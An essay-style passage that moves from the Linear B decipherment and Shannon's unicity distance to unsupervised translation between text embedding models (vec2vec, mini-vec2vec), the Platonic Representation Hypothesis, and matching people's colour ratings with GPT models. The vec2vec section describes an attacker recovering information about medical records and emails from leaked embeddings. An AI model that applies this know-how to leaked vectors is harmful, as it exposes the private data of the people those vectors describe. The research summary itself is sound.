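With so few constraints, almost any translation fits. The Czech scholar Bedřich Hrozný, famous for his work on Hittite, compared the signs with half a dozen other scripts and read one tablet as a record of saffron and a bad field. Scholars now read it as a list of leaseholders, including a priestess, with an amount of wheat. F. G. Gordon assumed that the language was related to Basque and read inventories as elegiac poems, in one case by holding the tablet upside down.

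### Counting the signs

Small vertical strokes on the tablets separate groups of two to eight signs. Other signs stand alone next to numerals, and many are recognisable pictures of men, horses or pots. This suggested that the groups spell words and the lone signs stand for whole things.

The groups use about 89 different signs. That is too many for an alphabet, which rarely has more than about thirty letters, and far too few for a script like Chinese, which has thousands of signs for whole words. It is also too few for a syllabary with a separate sign for every complicated syllable, such as "strength". That leaves a syllabary whose signs stand for simple syllables, mostly a consonant followed by a vowel. Japanese has one with 48 signs, and Greek speakers in Cyprus later used one with 54. A language with five vowels and twelve consonants, for example, would need 60 signs for the combinations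 and five for the vowels alone, or 65 in all.

Such a count depends on an accurate list of signs. Two marks may be different signs or the same sign in two people's handwriting, and a reader who does not know the script cannot easily tell. Counting one sign as two hides repetitions of the same word, while merging two signs creates false repetitions. The American scholar Emmett Bennett compared the variants and settled all but the rarest cases. His 1951 edition of the tablets from Pylos, on the Greek mainland, gave everyone a reliable list.

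Some meanings were already clear from the pictures and the arithmetic. A word in front of the sum at the bottom of a list had to mean "total". A word followed by the picture of a man and the number 1 was probably a name, and one followed by larger numbers of men on several tablets was probably an occupation. None of this required knowing how any sign was pronounced, so these meanings could later be used to check the sounds assigned to the signs.

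### Linking signs without knowing their sounds

Alice Kober, who taught classics at Brooklyn College, refused to start by guessing the language. She compiled some 180,000 index cards recording where each sign occurred and which signs stood next to it. She found that the word for "total" had one form for men and certain animals and another for women and other animals, so the language marked gender. She also found sets of words, now called Kober's triplets, that began alike but had different endings. She took them as evidence of inflection, in which a word's ending changes with its grammatical role.

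In Latin, for example, the word for "master" is *dominus*, *domini* or *domino*, depending on its role in the sentence. In a script of simple syllables, the last signs would be *nu*, *ni* and *no* (leaving out the final s). These signs share a consonant because the n belongs to the stem and only the vowel changes. Signs that replace each other at the end of the same word are therefore likely to share a consonant. Likewise, if *dominus* and *servus* become *domina* and *serva* in the feminine, the signs that end the feminine forms, *na* and *va*, share a vowel. In 1948, two years before her death, Kober published a small grid of ten signs arranged by shared consonants and vowels.

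The inference fails for a language like Japanese, which attaches separate particles to unchanging nouns, because the signs for the particles need not share a consonant. Ventris could set aside the possibility that Linear B recorded such a language because its nouns fell into several classes with different endings, whereas Japanese nouns all take the same particles.

He then used other kinds of evidence. Three signs, now numbered 08, 38 and 61, were very common at the beginning of words. In a syllabary of this type, every word that starts with a vowel must begin with a sign for a vowel alone, but inside a word such signs occur only after another vowel. The three signs were therefore probably plain vowels. Evans had thought that two of them were silent markers for "royal" and "religious" words. Ventris also used the scribes' corrections and inconsistent spellings. One scribe began a man's name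 with 38 and changed it to 28, which suggests that the two signs sounded alike.

By September 1951 Ventris had arranged about fifty signs in a grid with five columns for vowels and fifteen rows for consonants. One can estimate how much a grid helps from an ideal syllabary of 65 signs. Without a grid, there are 65! ways to pair the signs with the 65 syllables, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰. A complete and correct grid in which the row of plain vowels is known leaves only the twelve consonants and five vowels to name:

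12! × 5! ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰

The remaining choices are symmetries, like those of the four seasons. For example, all the alternations still hold if we swap the whole t row with the whole n row.

### What one place name settles

Ventris used the names of Cretan towns as anchors. In his last Work Note, dated 1 June 1952, he proposed that Kober's triplets were place names together with the adjectives made from them, like "Athens" and "Athenian". The triplets appeared in lists of very different goods, often in a fixed order, and many occurred at only one site. Place names are especially useful when the language is unknown, because they often outlive the language that produced them. Several English rivers are still called Avon, from a Celtic word for "river".

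Ventris began by guessing that sign 08 was *a*, because it was so common at the start of words. He also guessed that signs 06 and 37 were *na* and *ti*, because they looked almost the same as the Cypriot signs for those syllables. Resemblance alone is poor evidence. When the archaeologist John Myres used it to identify 32 signs, he got only 11 right or nearly right. In the grid, however, each guess also affected other signs. If 06 was *na* and 37 was *ti*, then everything in the row of 06 started with n and everything in the column of 37 ended in i. Sign 30 was in both that row and that column, so it had to be *ni*.

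Homer mentions Amnisos, the harbour town near Knossos. A script without signs for single consonants would have to spell it roughly *a-mi-ni-so*. Ventris therefore looked for a word of the form 08-?-30-?. The only suitable candidate in the tablets was 08-73-30-12, which made 73 *mi* and 12 *so*. The grid already had 73 in the i column, which fit *mi*.

The table shows the relevant part of his grid with the values that follow. It leaves out signs whose position he marked as doubtful.

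| | i | o | e | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 37 *ti* (guess) | 05 *to* | | 66 *ta* |
| s | 41 *si* | 12 *so* (Amnisos) | 55 *se* | 31 *sa* |
| n | 30 *ni* | 52 *no* | 24 *ne* | 06 *na* (guess) |
| m | 73 *mi* (Amnisos) | 15 *mo* | | 80 *ma* |

Three guesses and one name give values for thirteen signs, counting 08 but not the e column, whose vowel was still tentative. The table gives the wrong value for sign 55, which turned out to be *nu*.

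Ventris then tested these values on another very common word, 70-52-12. The grid gave *no* and *so* for the last two signs and put 70 in the o column, so the word read *?o-no-so*, with one consonant missing. With a k it is *ko-no-so*, or Knossos. A third word, 69-53-12, could be *tu-li-so*, the town of Tylissos, but Ventris thought this less certain because 69 was not yet in the grid.

None of this assumed that the language was Greek. Ventris had expected something like Etruscan for years, and Evans had convinced most scholars that the rulers of Knossos were not Greeks. But the adjectives formed from the place name Amnisos now read *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja*, which are the Greek *Amnisios* and *Amnisia* if the scribes left out a final s. The two forms of "total" read *to-so* and *to-sa*, close to the Greek for "so much". The words for "boy" and "girl", whose meanings were known from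 lists of women with their children, read *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*. Linguists had already reconstructed *korwos* and *korwa* as the early Greek forms of these words.

To get *ko-wo*, Ventris had to move sign 42 into the o column in place of sign 10. This correction also explained a class of nouns whose endings he had written as 10, 42 and 75. They now ended in *-eu*, *-ewo* and *-ewe*, much like old Greek nouns in *-eus*. He still called the exercise "a frivolous digression" and warned that it might end in absurdities.

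Chadwick tried the values himself in July. Within four days he had found 23 plausible Greek words, including some that Ventris had not noticed. *Evidence for Greek Dialect in the Mycenaean Archives* (Ventris and Chadwick, 1953) gave values for 65 signs. Later work showed that one of these values was completely wrong and refined a few others.

### The tripod tablet

All the words so far came from texts that Ventris had used to build the solution, so they could not show whether he had bent it to fit. The better test came from a tablet now called PY Ta 641. Carl Blegen, who directed the excavation at Pylos, found it in two pieces in June 1952, a few days after the date of the last Work Note. It was illegible until his team had cleaned it, and in May 1953 he wrote to Ventris that he had tried the proposed values on it. These are the clearest entries:

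| Reading with Ventris's values | Picture | Number | Meaning in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | cauldron on three legs | 2 | two tripods |
| *di-pa me-zo-e qe-to-ro-we* | pot with four handles | 1 | larger vessel, "four-eared" |
| *di-pa-e me-zo-e ti-ri-o-we-e* | pot with three handles | 2 | two larger vessels, "three-eared" |
| *di-pa me-wi-jo ti-ri-jo-we* | pot with three handles | 1 | smaller vessel, "three-eared" |
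| *di-pa me-wi-jo a-no-we* | pot without handles | 1 | smaller vessel, "earless" |

The Greeks called the handles of a pot its ears. Homer mentions a vessel called a *depas*. The ending *-de* in the first row is the Greek form for exactly two of something.

This was a held-out test because Ventris had fixed the values before anyone could read the tablet, and the pictures give the right answer without using the values. Wrong values would still have turned the signs into syllables, but there would have been no reason for those syllables to match the Greek words for the number of handles. Some of the agreement does not depend on the sounds. The same two signs begin the word next to the three-legged cauldrons and the word next to the three-handled pots, so they probably mean "three", whatever the language. Under Ventris's values, they also sound like Greek *tri-*.

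Leonard Palmer, a linguist at Oxford, found another clue of this sort. Ventris had worked out in 1951 that sign 78, attached to the end of a word, meant "and", based on its position in lists. The same sign begins the word for "four-eared". The language therefore had a word for "and" that sounded like the beginning of its word for "four". This is true of Greek (*te* and *tessares*, both from older forms with a kw sound) and its relative Sanskrit (*ca* and *catur*), but not of many other candidate languages.

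The match was not perfect. The tablet lists another type of jar as *qe-to*, a word with no certain Greek equivalent. In the second row of the table, the scribe wrote *me-zo-e*, the form for two vessels, but drew and counted only one. Chadwick calls this a slip. That is an easy way to excuse a mismatch, but it is reasonable here because the next entry needs exactly that form.

Other new texts gave the same result. In 1955 Chadwick found the missing end of a tablet with drawings of horse-like heads among damaged fragments in the museum at Iraklion. The words on the new piece were *i-qo* and *o-no*, "horses" and "asses". A list of women from Mycenae, excavated in the winter of 1957–58, included *a-re-ka-sa-da-ra* and *te-o-do-ra*, or Alexandra and Theodora.

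### The sceptics

Arthur Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh, made the most serious attack on the decipherment in 1956. He objected, among other things, that the argument might be circular. If Ventris had chosen the sign values to make certain words Greek, those words could not count as evidence. Chadwick replied that it no longer mattered where the values came from, because the words share their signs. He used an example from Palmer, in which an English message in code contains the nouns XYZ and ZYX, the verbs XY and ZY, and the adjectives XYYZ and YZZ. If X is G, Y is O and Z is D, the words are god, dog, go, do, good and odd. A decoder who reads the first noun as "pin" gets "nip" for the second, but then has to accept "piin" as an adjective. Chadwick gave eleven Linear B words that constrain one another in the same way, with every sign value appearing at least twice.

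Beattie also objected that the spelling rules were too loose. Linear B does not distinguish l from r, or k from g and kh, and it omits many consonants at the ends of syllables, so the sign *ka* could stand for as many as seventy syllables. Three such signs in a row would seem to allow 343,000 (70³) readings. Chadwick pointed out that many of these combinations exclude each other and that most of the rest are not words. A scribe who knew the people and goods on his list would have had little trouble reading it.

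Modern readers are worse off because they have no dictionary of Greek from that period. At least 65 per cent of the reasonably complete words are names of people and places, and a personal name often has several possible Greek readings with no way to choose between them. A word's translation can therefore remain ambiguous even when the values of its signs are secure.

Another sceptic, Douglas Young, told a story about fellows at a college dinner whose names, when spelled by Ventris's rules, could all be read as the names of Greek gods. Palaima (2020) replies that Young gives neither the names nor the number of diners, and that "Douglas Young" becomes *do-u-ka-ra jo-u-ka*, which resembles no god's name. Applying the rules to words that are certainly not Greek is a good control only if someone reports all the names and counts the matches.

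The German scholar Ernst Grumach asked whether the spelling rules merely made a foreign language look like Greek. The grammar is the best evidence against this. Linguists had worked out that the Greek plural *meizous*, "bigger", must come from an older form ending in *-oes*, and the tablets have *me-zo-e*. A decipherer who was forcing the texts into familiar Greek would not have produced such forms, which are awkward for anyone who knows only classical Greek.

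Some critics accused Ventris of having seen the tripod tablet before he announced his solution. Blegen replied that the pieces had only just come out of the ground and were unreadable. The critics then suggested, without evidence, that Ventris had secretly used a similar tablet and destroyed it. By the 1980s almost all specialists accepted the decipherment.

### How much text is enough?

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, answered this question for secret codes in 1949. He defined the unicity distance, the length of coded text at which only one key is likely to give a sensible message:

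unicity distance = H(K) / D

H(K) is the uncertainty about the key in bits, and D is the redundancy of the language in bits per letter. In a simple substitution code, each letter of the alphabet stands for another one. There are 26! possible keys, so H(K) is log₂ 26! ≈ 88 bits. A letter could carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits if all sequences of letters were equally likely, but English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1.5. The difference, D, is about 3.2 bits per letter, so H(K) / D is about 28 letters.

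Each additional letter eliminates most of the remaining wrong keys. After n letters, roughly 2^(88 − 3.2n) wrong keys on average still produce text that looks like English. That is about 17 million keys for 20 letters, less than one for 28 letters, and about one trillionth for 40 letters.

The formula applies when the codebreaker knows the type of code and the statistics of the language, every key is equally likely, and there is unlimited time to try them all. Under these assumptions, Linear B would have been easy to decipher. A key for 65 signs has log₂ 65! ≈ 302 bits, so with even one bit of redundancy per sign, about 300 signs would be enough to determine the key, and archaeologists had found thousands of tablets.

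The calculation fails if the text is in a language the decipherer does not know. The decipherer then cannot recognise a correct result, so the formula has no usable D, and more text does not fix this. Having many known languages to try matters much less, since a thousand candidates would add only log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 bits to the key. Loose spelling rules are also a milder problem. They let more strings pass as Greek, which lowers D and raises the amount of text required. Kober's method did not depend on knowing the language, because alternating endings can reveal shared consonants in an inflected language that nobody knows, although it takes many texts before the same alternations recur often enough to trust.

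### Linear A

Scholars can write out much of the text in Linear A, an older Cretan script, in Roman letters, but they have not identified its language. Many of its signs look like Linear B signs, so scholars usually give them the same sound values. Names that occur in both scripts in slightly different forms provide some support for this. Scholars know that *ku-ro* means something like "total" because it stands in front of sums, but they have not found a convincing match for the word in any known language.

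In a 1967 postscript, Chadwick described attempts to read Linear A as Hittite, as the related language Luvian, and as a Semitic language. Each had produced a few plausible words, and he saw no way to judge which, if any, was right. Palmer, for example, interpreted *a-sa-sa-ra* as a Luvian title meaning "the Mistress", but Maurice Pope pointed out that it never occurs as a complete word. Chadwick thought it at least as likely that the language had died out without relatives. Linear A also had only about one twenty-fifth as much text as Linear B, too little to build a grid like Ventris's.

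More recent work on Linear A still has to argue from the word forms alone. *Reflections on Morphology in the Language of the Linear A Libation Formula* (Thomas, 2022) discusses a phrase that recurs on religious offerings, in which *a-sa-sa-ra-me* sometimes appears as *ja-sa-sa-ra-me* in the same position. The extra sound could be a prefix meaning "to" or "in", or a trace of a consonant for which the script had no sign. Scholars have not agreed on what type of language Linear A records. One proposal compares its word forms to verbs in Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, because Nahuatl verbs express in one word what other languages express in a sentence.

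### Decipherment by neural network

Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019) automated part of the task in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*. Their system looks for cognates, which are words in two languages that descend from the same ancestor, such as English "foal" and Greek *polos*. A neural network, guided by patterns from the history of real languages, learns which characters of the lost language tend to correspond to which characters of the known one. The system alternates between learning these correspondences and matching the two vocabularies, without starting from a seed dictionary. It treats the matching as a flow problem, in which units of flow pass from words of the lost language to words of the known one, and the best matching has the lowest total cost.

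The system found the right Greek word for 67.3 per cent of the Linear B cognates. For Ugaritic, an ancient Semitic language from Syria, it improved on the best earlier result by 5.5 percentage points. But the researchers gave it signs that were already sorted and words that were already separated, and told it to match them to Greek. Bennett had spent years on the sign list, and Ventris had considered Greek so unlikely that he tried it last. The 67.3 per cent score also covers only words that have a Greek cognate, so it does not measure how well the system would handle a tablet full of unfamiliar names.

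In 2021 Luo, Barzilay and colleagues removed two of these advantages. Their new model could handle text without complete word divisions, and it could compare several known languages to find the closest relative. It identified the right relatives for Gothic and Ugaritic. For Iberian, a language of ancient Spain that scholars can pronounce but not understand, its results gave no strong evidence for the old theory of a link with Basque.

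## Translation between text embedding models without paired examples

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which learns to convert one text embedding model's vectors into another's. Text embedding models turn a whole passage into one vector, and two models usually give the same passage unrelated vectors. Vec2vec is built to work without anchors like the translated sentences that Zhou and colleagues used.

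In this scenario, an attacker has leaked vectors from an unknown model, knows only that they come from English text, and can run a different embedding model on any text. The leaked vectors and the attacker's own come from different passages, so a vector in one set has no true counterpart in the other. In that respect, the problem is harder than aligning words across languages, where most words do have a counterpart.

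### How vec2vec works

The system consists of several small neural networks. An input adapter A₁ takes vectors from the first model into a shared space, and A₂ does the same for the second model. A common network T processes the result, and output adapters B₁ and B₂ lead back to the two original spaces. To translate a vector x from the first model to the second, vec2vec computes

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

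F₂ translates in the other direction. R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x))) takes a vector into the shared space and back to where it started.

As in adversarial word alignment, discriminators are trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones. Each model's space has one discriminator, and two more in the shared space push the two models' vectors towards the same distribution.

Fooling the discriminators only ensures that the translated cloud has the right overall distribution. Suppose a quarter of all passages are about sport, a quarter about cookery, a quarter about law and a quarter about medicine. A translator could send sport to cookery, cookery to law, law to medicine and medicine to sport. Each translated vector would look genuine and the cloud would have the right shape, but every passage would be in the wrong place. Jha and colleagues therefore add three losses, averaged over the training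 vectors and applied in both directions:

- Reconstruction, ‖R₁(x) − x‖², penalises information lost on the way into the shared space and back.
- Cycle consistency, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², penalises differences between a vector and the result of translating it to the other space and back.
- Vector space preservation compares dot products between pairs of vectors, with the aim that translation should leave the similarities between passages as they were.

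The first two losses don't rule out the mix-up of topics. Reconstruction never uses the translation, and the cycle loss is zero as long as F₂ reverses whatever F₁ did. The third loss can rule it out, because the wrong translation changes the distances if, for example, law lies closer to medicine than medicine does to sport. The only errors it cannot detect are those that come from symmetries like those of the four seasons. Real collections of text probably have few such symmetries, because topics differ in size, spread and spacing.

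### How well it works

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million passages from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. To test the translators, they embedded 65,536 new passages with both models, so they knew the correct target vector for each passage. They split the passages into batches of 8,192 and, for each translated vector, ranked all the target vectors in the batch by cosine similarity. Top-1 accuracy is the share of passages whose correct target vector ranks first. Mean rank is the average position of the correct target vector, which would be about 4,096 for random guesses.

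Translating from the model gte to the model gtr gave a top-1 accuracy of 0.91 and a mean rank of 2.64. Across all 20 directions between the five main models, accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. The six directions among gte, e5 and stella are little evidence that translation works, because all three models build on the earlier network BERT, and comparing their vectors without translation already identifies the right passage at least 99 per cent of the time. In the other fourteen directions, comparing untranslated vectors almost never identifies the right passage.

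The method needs all its parts and a lot of data. Accuracy from gte to gtr fell to zero when Jha and colleagues removed any one of the cycle loss, the vector space preservation loss or the discriminators in the shared space. With a million gtr vectors, accuracy was 0.01 with 10,000 gte vectors, 0.81 with 50,000 and 0.92 with 500,000.

Results also depend on where training starts. Of 15 runs between related models, 14 reached 80 per cent accuracy in the allotted time, compared with only 3 of 15 between unrelated models. Jha and colleagues trained several translators and kept the best. As with word alignment, an attacker who has no paired examples cannot choose between translators by accuracy.

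The translators did well on tweets but much worse on medical records. Accuracy in translating from gte to gtr fell to 0.12, with a mean rank of 257 among 8,192 records. Accuracy from granite, a multilingual model, to gte fell from 0.95 to 0.08. Between the related models gte and e5, translating the vectors reduced the share of records identified from 98 to 54 per cent.

Results were also poor for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Translation between gte and CLIP failed completely in both directions. Translation worked better with Granite, reaching an accuracy of 0.35 from Granite into CLIP and 0.72 from CLIP into Granite.

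A translated vector can reveal a record's subject even when it doesn't identify the exact record. Jha and colleagues compared the vectors of medical records translated from granite to gte with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions. The ten closest descriptions included at least one correct one for 36 per cent of records, compared with 13 per cent without translation. They also turned translated vectors of company emails back into text. For the best pairs of models, a language model judged that 80 per cent of the resulting texts leaked information about the original email. The test used only 50 emails and counted any leak, however small. In one case, a note that an expense report was ready for approval became a text about an "upcoming expense statement".

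### A simpler method

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, gets similar results without discriminators:

1. Subtract the average vector from each set and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Group each set into 20 clusters and match the cluster centres across the two sets by their similarities to one another, which is a small quadratic assignment problem. Do this 30 times with new clusters.
3. Describe each passage by its similarities to all the matched centres. Pair each source passage with the average of the 50 target passages whose descriptions are most like its own.
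4. Solve the Procrustes problem for these rough pairs, then improve the rotation by repeatedly matching neighbours and solving again.

The cluster centres act as anchors, although nobody knows in advance which ones correspond to each other. Some of the 30 matchings will be wrong, but combining them makes the descriptions less sensitive to any single mistake.

Dar used 60,000 passages, including those for testing. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while training vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar's accuracy was at least 0.96 in all 20 directions, and 0.98 from gte to gtr. Because the final map is close to a rotation, this result also shows that the models arrange their embeddings in nearly the same way. vec2vec's success could not show this, because its networks can bend the space.

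A linear map is less flexible, though, because it cannot correct a difference in layout that involves bending. Dar also tested only the five text models on the original kind of passage, and did not test the medical records or CLIP. With 20 clusters, the search often settled on a worse solution for gtr and gte. This happened less often with 30 clusters, and even the failed runs were about 90 per cent accurate.

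### Why average cosine misleads

Jha and colleagues also report the average cosine similarity between each translated vector and its correct target. The table compares this with the other two measures for translation from gte to gtr.

| Method | Average cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2.64 |
| vec2vec without vector space preservation | 0.58 | 0.00 | 4,197 |
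| vec2vec without the cycle loss | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| vec2vec without discriminators in the shared space | 0.49 | 0.00 | 3,897 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0.00 | 3,064 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.52 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

The optimal transport baseline uses the Gromov–Wasserstein method to match two whole sets of vectors at once. Jha and colleagues gave it an advantage by using the same 8,192 passages on both sides. It still found practically no correct matches, but its cosine was almost as high as vec2vec's. From granite to gte, optimal transport had a cosine of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.00, while vec2vec had a cosine of 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.95.

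This happens because all the vectors from one model tend to point partly in the same direction. Dar estimates that the average vector is roughly 30 to 70 per cent as long as a typical vector. Suppose every vector has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length 0.7 and an individual part at right angles to it. A translator that always returns the shared part is useless, yet its output has a cosine of 0.7 with every correct answer. The optimal transport baseline does something similar when the match is uncertain, because it returns a weighted average of many target vectors. Ranking reveals the problem because the shared part is the same for all the candidates and so cannot help the correct one come first.

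The figure for mini-vec2vec, by contrast, is low because mini-vec2vec removes the average vector before measuring the cosine, which keeps the part the vectors share from raising the score.

Cosine similarity also fails to reflect the failure on medical records. For translation from granite to gte, it was 0.85 on medical records, close to the 0.87 on Wikipedia passages, even though accuracy collapsed. The baseline's cosine rose from 0.85 on Wikipedia passages to 0.92 on medical records, which suggests that the records' embeddings lie closer together. An error that is harmless among varied passages can then be large enough to cause a match with the wrong record.

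### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Translation without pairs can work only if separately trained models arrange their embeddings in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that they would because neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from images instead of text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and texts are shadows of the same world.

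Huh and colleagues expect convergence for three reasons. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for models that learn to tell which observations occur together. Under idealised conditions, the dot product of two items' vectors comes to equal, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information

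PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If two things appear together four times as often as chance would predict, this is log 4, or about 1.39. Suppose that photographs and captions record the same events one to one. The probabilities are then the same in both, and so are the dot products that the two models learn. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection, which is the condition that a Procrustes map needs.

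The proof fails if photographs and captions carry different information, as they do in practice. Huh and colleagues suggest that convergence then stops at a level set by the information that photographs and captions share. They tested vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each captioned image, they found the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

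*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports an alignment score of about 0.5 between two language models. On the same dataset, one of them and a vision model scored at most 0.143 over all pairs of their layers. The success of vec2vec between text models is therefore evidence about the easier case. Jha and colleagues limit their version of the hypothesis to models with the same training objective and the same type of data.

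### Tests that correct for model size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can appear more similar for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Measures such as linear CKA, which compares two models' whole tables of dot products, give even unrelated vectors a positive score, and this score grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

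To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, then recomputed the best score over all layers. They repeated this many times and took the value τ that about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and anything below τ counts as zero. If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.20, the calibrated score is 0.125.

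Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They present this as a weaker form of the hypothesis rather than a refutation, and name it after Plato's student Aristotle.

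*Back into Plato's Cave* objects that this agreement may not be very local, because ten neighbours among 1,024 items make up about 1 per cent of the collection, which is still a broad category. When the collection grew to 15 million items, the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but pairs of models for the same type of data kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62. The score for vision and language stayed stable if the neighbourhood grew along with the collection. Longer captions brought the two closer only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

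In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once by comparing the identity of neighbours on a small scale with numerical similarities on a large one. You, Jang and colleagues therefore looked at the identity of links on a large scale, by counting how many links two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. After calibration, this overlap also grew with the models' ability, so the agreement is not confined to small neighbourhoods.

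They then asked whether the shared links also have the same length. If a link has length D in one model and D′ in the other, after rescaling, it counts with a weight of

exp(−|log D − log D′| / t)

where a smaller t is stricter. At t = 0.01, a difference of 1 per cent reduces the weight to 0.37, and the scores fell to less than 6 per cent of their original value. At t = 1 they kept about 85 per cent, which suggests that the lengths typically differ by something like 15 to 20 per cent. The distances therefore agree roughly but not precisely. The advantage of more capable models also shrank as the requirement became stricter.

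Papers also disagree about whether that advantage continues. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that agreement with vision models levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* attributes much of the leveling off to short and noisy captions. Agreement correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test when the captions were careful human descriptions of the images, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions.

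Language models differ in fine detail too. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared the distances between sentences in 16 models. The correlation between two models averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods. Some of this drop may be statistical, because the distances between nearby sentences are so similar that small errors can change their order. Wu and Khosla compared agreement at different scales within the same pair of models, so their result is compatible with that of Gröger and colleagues, who measured how agreement changes as models improve.

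In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation for why models agree more on which items are neighbours than on the distances between them. They propose that models assign an item the same attributes but weight those attributes differently. A robin and a sparrow share many attributes, so any good model places them close together, but how close depends on the weights. The researchers also found that subtracting the average vector, the first step of mini-vec2vec, makes models agree more. Models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, presumably because their training data contained more examples of the common words.

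### What overall shape can settle

A rotation can pick the right passage out of 8,192 even if models disagree about fine detail, because a translated vector only has to land closer to its own target than to any other. Suppose the translation misses its target by 0.5 and the nearest other passage is 1.2 from the target. That passage is then at least 0.7 from the translated vector, so the right one comes first. The order of the other passages doesn't matter, so those at distances of 1.2, 1.25 and 1.3 from the target can change places without affecting the result. If another passage lies only 0.4 from the target, the same error can select the wrong one, which may be what happens with medical records.

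The overall shape of the embeddings can be enough to identify individual passages when the models are similar and the passages are well spread out. Between vision and language models, the evidence supports matching only broad categories. The evidence also favors methods that begin with a coarse match, as mini-vec2vec does with its clusters, over methods that require every small distance to match.

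Vec2vec uses geometry to translate a vector from one model's space into another's. The attacker can interpret the result only because they can run the second model on texts whose meaning is known, such as disease descriptions. Those texts and their vectors are the anchors that link the translated vector to human language, so these results do not show that the models share human concepts.

Two models can also agree because they have the same faults. If two embedding models both respond to the length of a passage or to standard phrases on web pages, a good translator will preserve those features as faithfully as the topic. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for what gives a representation its content, and so risks mistaking a spurious correlation for genuine representation.

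Huh and colleagues raise the related concern that models could converge on human-like representations because researchers often try to make AI systems that reason and perform like people, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues also cite studies in which people and vision models judged the similarity of images in much the same way. Such comparisons are more direct evidence that people and models share concepts than any agreement between two models.

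## Matching a language model's colour similarities to people's

People and language models can both rate how similar two colours are, which makes colour a good subject for comparing them directly. Masafumi Oizumi at the University of Tokyo, Naotsugu Tsuchiya at Monash University and their colleagues built tables of these ratings for 93 colours, then tried to match the colours in one table to those in another with the labels hidden. They matched groups of people with each other in *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025), and people with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024).

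### Collecting the ratings

Native English speakers took part online. They saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated the difference on an eight-point scale. The researchers dropped anyone who failed attention checks or rated repeated pairs too inconsistently, which left 426 people with typical colour vision. Another 257 people reported being colour-blind, and a screening test supported this. Most of them probably had some form of red–green colour blindness.

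The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Nobody rated more than 162 pairs, so the tables describe groups, not individuals. To compare people with each other, the researchers drew two separate groups of 128. For each group, they placed the colours as points in a space so that the distances between them approximated the group's ratings, then used those distances as the group's table.

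The models received each colour as a hex code, a six-character code for the amounts of red, green and blue in it. The prompt contained no colour names and asked for a rating from 0 to 7 for each pair. Kawakita and colleagues averaged five answers per pair. A hex code still identifies its colour, so GPT-4 could use anything it had learned about that colour. Only the matching procedure ran without the colour labels.

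### Gromov–Wasserstein matching

The four-point example paired each word with exactly one pattern. Gromov–Wasserstein matching allows a soft assignment, in which a colour can be split among several others. Let D be the people's table, D′ the model's table, and Γ_ik the weight that links colour i in the first to colour k in the second. Each colour has the same total weight, so every row and column of Γ adds up to 1/93. The method looks for the Γ that minimises the sum, over all i, j, k and l, of

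(D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

A term is large when Γ links i to k and j to l but the distance between i and j differs from the distance between k and l.

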